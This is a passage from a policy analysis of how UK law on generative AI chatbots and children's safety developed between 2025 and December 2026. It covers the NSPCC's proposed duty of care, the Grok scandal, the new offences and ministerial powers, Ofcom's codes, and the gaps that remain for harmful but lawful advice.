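The premise therefore holds, but more narrowly than talk of "unregulated" AI suggests. The House of Commons science committee later urged the government to regulate generative AI and close loopholes in the Act, according to 5Rights' *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*. By December 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) itself referred to a gap.

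### Objections to the duty

Finding a gap in the law does not prove that a general duty of care is the best way to fill it. Parliament could instead extend the Online Safety Act to all chatbots or ban particular tools.

There is also some reason to doubt how much a new duty would achieve. In the uncorrected transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair of a House of Lords inquiry cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties began. Nine months is a short time, and weak enforcement could produce the same result as a badly designed law. Still, the finding is discouraging for anyone who expects a duty on AI companies to make children safer quickly.

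Businesses usually object to the cost and delay of testing, which takes staff and time that a small company can spare less easily than Google can. The NSPCC can reply that a duty to take reasonable steps is adjustable, so a homework app would not need the same testing as a general image generator. Most people Savanta surveyed also said they would accept some delay.

The charity went further and asked the government to "slow down artificial intelligence action plans" until a statutory duty was in place. This is harder to defend as a safety measure. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published that same month, dealt largely with computing capacity, skills and the use of AI in public services, and delaying a data centre would not make any chatbot safer for children. The demand makes sense as political pressure, because it would have given ministers who wanted their plan a reason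 to legislate.

Lawyers may worry more about what would count as a breach. A chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, and specialists may disagree about which answer was good. The best reply is to judge the company's conduct instead of the single answer, including whether it tested with children in mind and responded to complaints. The Department for Education's schools guidance already works a little like this, setting outcomes without prescribing how suppliers must reach them. A regulator would still have to publish codes with examples, or companies would have to guess what the duty requires.

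Another duty would further complicate the Online Safety Act, which is already long and complicated. But the existing boundary is complicated too, because two chatbots can give a child the same sentence and be subject to different legal duties if only one of them searched the web first. A duty that applied to both would be simpler for parents to understand, and possibly for companies, provided that Parliament removed the overlaps.

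Freely downloadable models are a more serious difficulty. Once a developer releases one, anyone can copy it, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Terre des Hommes Netherlands also notes that open-source design allows such malicious manipulation. A duty of care could still cover what the developer did before release, such as cleaning the data and testing how easily the safeguards can be removed. It could also cover sites that host altered versions. But it would not stop an anonymous offender who already has a copy on his own computer, and it would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. The duty would probably protect children who use mainstream products more than those targeted by determined offenders.

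Finally, children could lose access to tools that help them. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that many would be affected. Children who spoke to Terre des Hommes Netherlands were worried about the risks but mostly wanted to keep the benefits. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against extending age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media to chatbots, and considers these measures ineffective. Writing for an American technology policy think tank, she prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

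A duty of care does not require a company to shut children out, and Sherwood himself said that young people can benefit from the technology's opportunities for creativity. But a company that risks a penalty for harming a child, and none for turning one away, may decide that the cheapest reasonable step is to exclude everyone under 18. Parliament could reduce that risk by telling the regulator to weigh what children would lose. That would not settle what to do about companion chatbots, because the NSPCC now wants to remove the feature that some children value in them.

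## Reception and changes in UK law, January 2025 to December 2026

The press mostly repeated what the NSPCC had sent out. LBC published its story at 12:04 a.m. on 28 January 2025, presumably as an embargo lifted. It included the charity's demands, its poll and a long statement from Chris Sherwood, but no reply from the government or any AI company. DIGIT, NEN and others similarly repeated the findings or the poll. No company or academic appears to have published a substantial critique of the paper.

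We can't infer much from the lack of criticism. The paper describes kinds of harm without estimating how common they are, so sceptics have little to dispute, and an AI company would gain nothing from arguing publicly with a children's charity about abuse images. But without criticism, the paper's claims have had no real public test.

The Internet Watch Foundation supported the NSPCC in the same LBC story. Derek Ray-Hill, the foundation's interim chief executive, wanted developers to assess models before selling them, and called "the upcoming AI Bill" a key opportunity to add safeguards. Feryal Clark came closest to giving an official response when she replied in Parliament that services covered by the Online Safety Act already had to deal with AI-generated content.

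Sherwood returned to the subject in March 2025, telling Bancroft that generative AI could be "much more pernicious than social media has been". His six-point plan for children, which he was about to launch in Parliament, called for new legislation on the risks from AI. The other five points, several of them expensive, were reform of children's social care, early years support, safeguards for home-schooled children, a ban on smacking in England and guaranteed therapy for victims of sexual abuse.

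By the time of that interview, the Crime and Policing Bill was already in the Commons and proposed an offence of optimising an AI model to make abuse images. The NSPCC had published its paper less than six weeks earlier, so the paper is unlikely to be the source of the offence.

### Grok and the promise to cover every chatbot

A year later, a scandal over Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, brought front-page coverage of the gap in the law. People had used Grok to make sexualised images without consent, mainly of women and children. In January 2026 Ofcom opened a formal investigation into Musk's social network, X, where the images were circulating. According to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), the concerns covered possible intimate image abuse, possible child sexual abuse material, and pornography that children could see.

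Ofcom could investigate X because its users share posts with one another. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) later explained that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way because of the scope of the Online Safety Act.

In February 2026 the government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, linked the promise to Ofcom's admission that it lacked the power to deal with Grok. The promise would give the NSPCC part of what it had wanted, a legal obligation on companies, but it covered only illegal content. There is no sign that the charity's paper prompted the promise.

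### The two Acts of April 2026

Two Acts became law on 29 April 2026. The Crime and Policing Act created new crimes and gave ministers a power over chatbots. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act gave ministers a separate power over children's access to online services.

The new crimes concern tools as well as images. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists offences of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. Parallel offences cover "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Both companies and individuals can commit these offences. This closes the gap in the criminal law that Internet Matters pointed out in 2024.

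The Act also requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report, but this duty applies only once the image is online. The tool offences cover only tools that somebody has made or adapted for the purpose. A blackmailer may get the same result from a general image generator. The NSPCC's duty of care would require the generator's developer to consider beforehand how a blackmailer might use it, which these offences do not.

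Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act adds section 216A to the Online Safety Act, but the new section does not itself require anything of chatbot companies. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), by the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes it as "a discretionary power" for a minister to make regulations bringing unregulated generative AI services under the Online Safety Act. The regulations could exempt some kinds of service, cover companies abroad and give Ofcom enforcement powers. A minister may use the power only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI to commit "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most important for services to prevent.

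Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that the rule on chatbots covered only illegal content because it had to concern crime to fit into a policing bill. She called the result "a partial solution", since the problems with chatbots also include mental health and addiction.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act is wider because its section 70 adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers act against any "risk of harm" to children, whether or not a crime is involved. They can require a company to keep children below a given age off a service or away from one of its features, or to limit the hours when children use it. The Act also requires the minister to act on the government's consultation about children online, but lets the minister decide which rules are appropriate.

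Section 214A is about access, so a minister could probably use it to take personalised companions away from children, as the NSPCC now wants. It is much less clear whether the minister could use it to require better answers for children who still have access. A duty of care would cover both, since a company would have to consider whether a feature was suitable for children at all and how it behaved when they used it.

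Critics also disliked the way ministers had taken these powers. Both are "Henry VIII" powers, which let ministers change an Act of Parliament through regulations. Parliament can debate and reject the regulations but cannot amend them. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told Yan that shortcuts of this kind "leave holes for companies to exploit". Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist, thought the powers called for caution but did not give ministers unlimited power. A duty of care in a separate bill would have received closer scrutiny but would probably have taken longer.

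### The plans of June and July 2026

On 15 June 2026 the government announced that it would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. Its *Fact sheet* (2026) said the government planned to follow the Australian model. The announcement also covered chatbots. Chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content would have to keep out everyone under 18, and other chatbots would not be allowed to offer children sexually explicit role play.

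In July, DSIT published *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's formal response to its consultation. Chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on users under 18, at intervals that ministers have yet to decide. On harmful mental health advice, the government said it would work with regulators and consider "all options", including banning children from some chatbots if other measures were insufficient. The government firmly committed to making a rule on breaks, but on mental health advice it committed to little beyond working on the problem.

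In the full consultation, 80% of respondents saw particular risks where chatbots mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16 to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. These people chose to respond, so the figures may overstate public concern. They may help explain why ministers turned to emotional dependence, which was not among the NSPCC's seven risks in 2025. The part on chatbots mentions the charity's support for children and its role in a schools education project, but not its 2025 paper.

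DSIT also said that the Online Safety Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most, which suggests a smaller gap in the law than some of the campaigning had implied. Those services must act on content harmful to children, such as instructions for an eating disorder, as well as on illegal content. There is still a case for covering the rest, since companies can change how a chatbot works and children can switch to a different one. But a new law that only added the remaining services would make less difference to most children than the phrase "all chatbots" suggests.

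### Nude images and Ofcom's codes

In September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the Commons that Apple and Google had offered significant commitments on nude images but had not gone far enough, according to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026). She promised an Act requiring large technology companies to build protections into children's phones and tablets to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images. She said she would reconsider if the companies built these protections first. Apps that children use would also have to block nudity. Her opening statement did not mention chatbots.

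Such a block would not have stopped the blackmailer who demanded £50 from a 14-year-old boy, because the blackmailer made the fake on another device. But it might have weakened the threat, because sending the picture to the boy's classmates would do less damage if they could not open it on their phones.

Ofcom's changes in November were closer to completion. It published its final decisions on 16 November 2026 in *Statement* (2025), a page it had opened for a consultation in 2025. Certain services should use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images, including newly made AI images, which hash matching misses. Services should also ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content, and use reliable age checks if they want to apply their grooming protections only to children. Measures that stop strangers from contacting children work even when a stranger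 has a convincing fake photograph.

These measures are in codes of practice, which recommend ways for companies to meet their existing duties under the Act and do not extend it to any more chatbots. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) shows that Ofcom sent the new versions to the secretary of state on the same day, and they still had to go through Parliament.

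### The position in December 2026

On 8 December 2026 the government laid its first regulations on children's access to social media before Parliament. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) says that from 26 May 2027 the platforms concerned must use age checks to keep out under-16s. Business Quarter's *Britain sets deadline for social media restrictions* (2026) says that Ofcom will publish the list of platforms by 7 May and that Parliament still has to approve the regulations.

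The regulations apply to platforms where users can see one another's content, so they don't cover an ordinary one-to-one chatbot. A 12-year-old could lose her Instagram account but keep using the chatbot that led her to think she had anxiety. The ban may do more to reduce fake nudes, because strangers can find fewer photographs of a child who has no public account, although friends and parents could still post pictures of her.

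On the same day DCMS opened a consultation on how to use section 216A. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to lay regulations under this power later that year. The consultation covers chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Companies covered by the rules would have to assess the risk of their service producing illegal content and take steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine those that did not up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

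This is quite close in form to what the NSPCC asked for, but differs mainly in the harms it covers. It would cover abuse material and much grooming and sexual harassment, but would leave out a great deal of bad advice, lawful bullying and misleading advertising.

| Measure | Where it comes from | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offences for tools made to generate abuse images | Crime and Policing Act | Passed by Parliament in April 2026 |
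| Illegal-content duties for the remaining chatbots | Section 216A | Consultation open, no regulations laid |
| No social media accounts for under-16s | Section 214A | Regulations laid, awaiting approval |
| No sexualised chatbots for under-18s | June announcement | No regulations laid |
| Regular breaks from chatbots for under-18s | July response | No regulations laid |
| Detection of previously unidentified abuse images | Ofcom's codes | Awaiting the parliamentary process |
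| General duty of care on generative AI companies | The NSPCC's demand | No government commitment |

DCMS has promised its next regulations by May 2027. They cover strangers, livestreaming, overnight curfews and feeds that children can view without an account, but not chatbots. DSIT had said in July that it would introduce further regulations within a year, so the measures on breaks and sexual role play are not yet late.

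### When the advice is harmful but lawful

The hardest case for the new law is the 16-year-old boy whose father shouted at him and kicked him. A chatbot told the boy to stay calm. The new offences do not apply because nobody used the chatbot to make an abuse image. Regulations under section 216A would probably not help either, because bad advice to a frightened boy is not in itself a crime.

If the chatbot instead searches the web and the Online Safety Act already covers it, the company has duties on content harmful to children. The House of Commons Library says this includes material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, serious violence and bullying. Advice not to provoke a violent father doesn't clearly belong in any of those categories. Sherwood's other example in The House, a 17-year-old girl who uses AI to count calories so that she "stays in a certain bracket", comes closer,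 but Ofcom would still have to decide whether counting calories amounted to promoting an eating disorder.

The July measures do not fit the boy's case well. He asked about abuse at home, and a company could argue that this was not a request for mental health advice. The medicines regulator can act on chatbots that claim to diagnose or treat a mental health condition, but a general chatbot may make no such claim. A compulsory break would have left the bad answer on his screen. It could also do harm if it interrupted a child who was describing abuse, unless it came with Childline's number.

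Section 214A could keep him off the chatbot. That would have spared him the answer, but it would not have helped him understand that he was being abused or find out where to get help.

A duty of care would apply to what the company had done before he typed anything. Children do tell chatbots about violence at home, so a careful company could foresee it, test how its system responded and train it to direct them to help. The duty would not guarantee a good reply, but it would give a regulator grounds to act against a company that had never tested for this. None of the measures in the table clearly provides those grounds.

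### Verdicts on the new law

Sherwood made much the same argument in May 2026, the month after the two Acts passed. He welcomed the offence covering AI tools that make abuse images and the extension of the law on "manuals" for abusers. But he called the Crime and Policing Act "nowhere near enough" and wrote that "we cannot regulate AI only at the point where it becomes criminal". He wanted a framework that also covered lawful harm. His article appeared before the June and July announcements, neither of which would create that framework.

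He also reported that Voice of Online Youth had met Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, in April to talk about AI, friendship and mental health. The NSPCC's young advisers therefore had access to the minister responsible, though the meeting alone is not evidence that they changed what she did.

In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), the law firm Stephenson Harwood found the same weakness in the Crime and Policing Act and thought section 214A might partly address it. The firm's example of dangerous but lawful content was material encouraging people to harm or kill themselves. This was a poor example because DCMS lists such material among the illegal content that its proposals would cover. The boy's case illustrates the gap better.

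Others doubt that age limits are the right approach. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, prefers safer design to bans. Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, welcomed the under-16 regulations but said that "naming platforms is not enough" and that the government must tackle addictive design. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) also quotes Anna Sabine of the Liberal Democrats, who called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and feared that children would move to smaller and possibly more harmful platforms. The government would presumably reply that its rules are about design too, since a platform can escape the ban by dropping features such as the infinite feed. That reply works for social media but does not address how a chatbot should be designed for a child who is allowed to use it.

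A general duty on AI companies would probably need a new Act, because neither power is broad enough to create one. The AI bill that Ray-Hill was expecting in January 2025 had not appeared by December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had indicated that international principles should come first.
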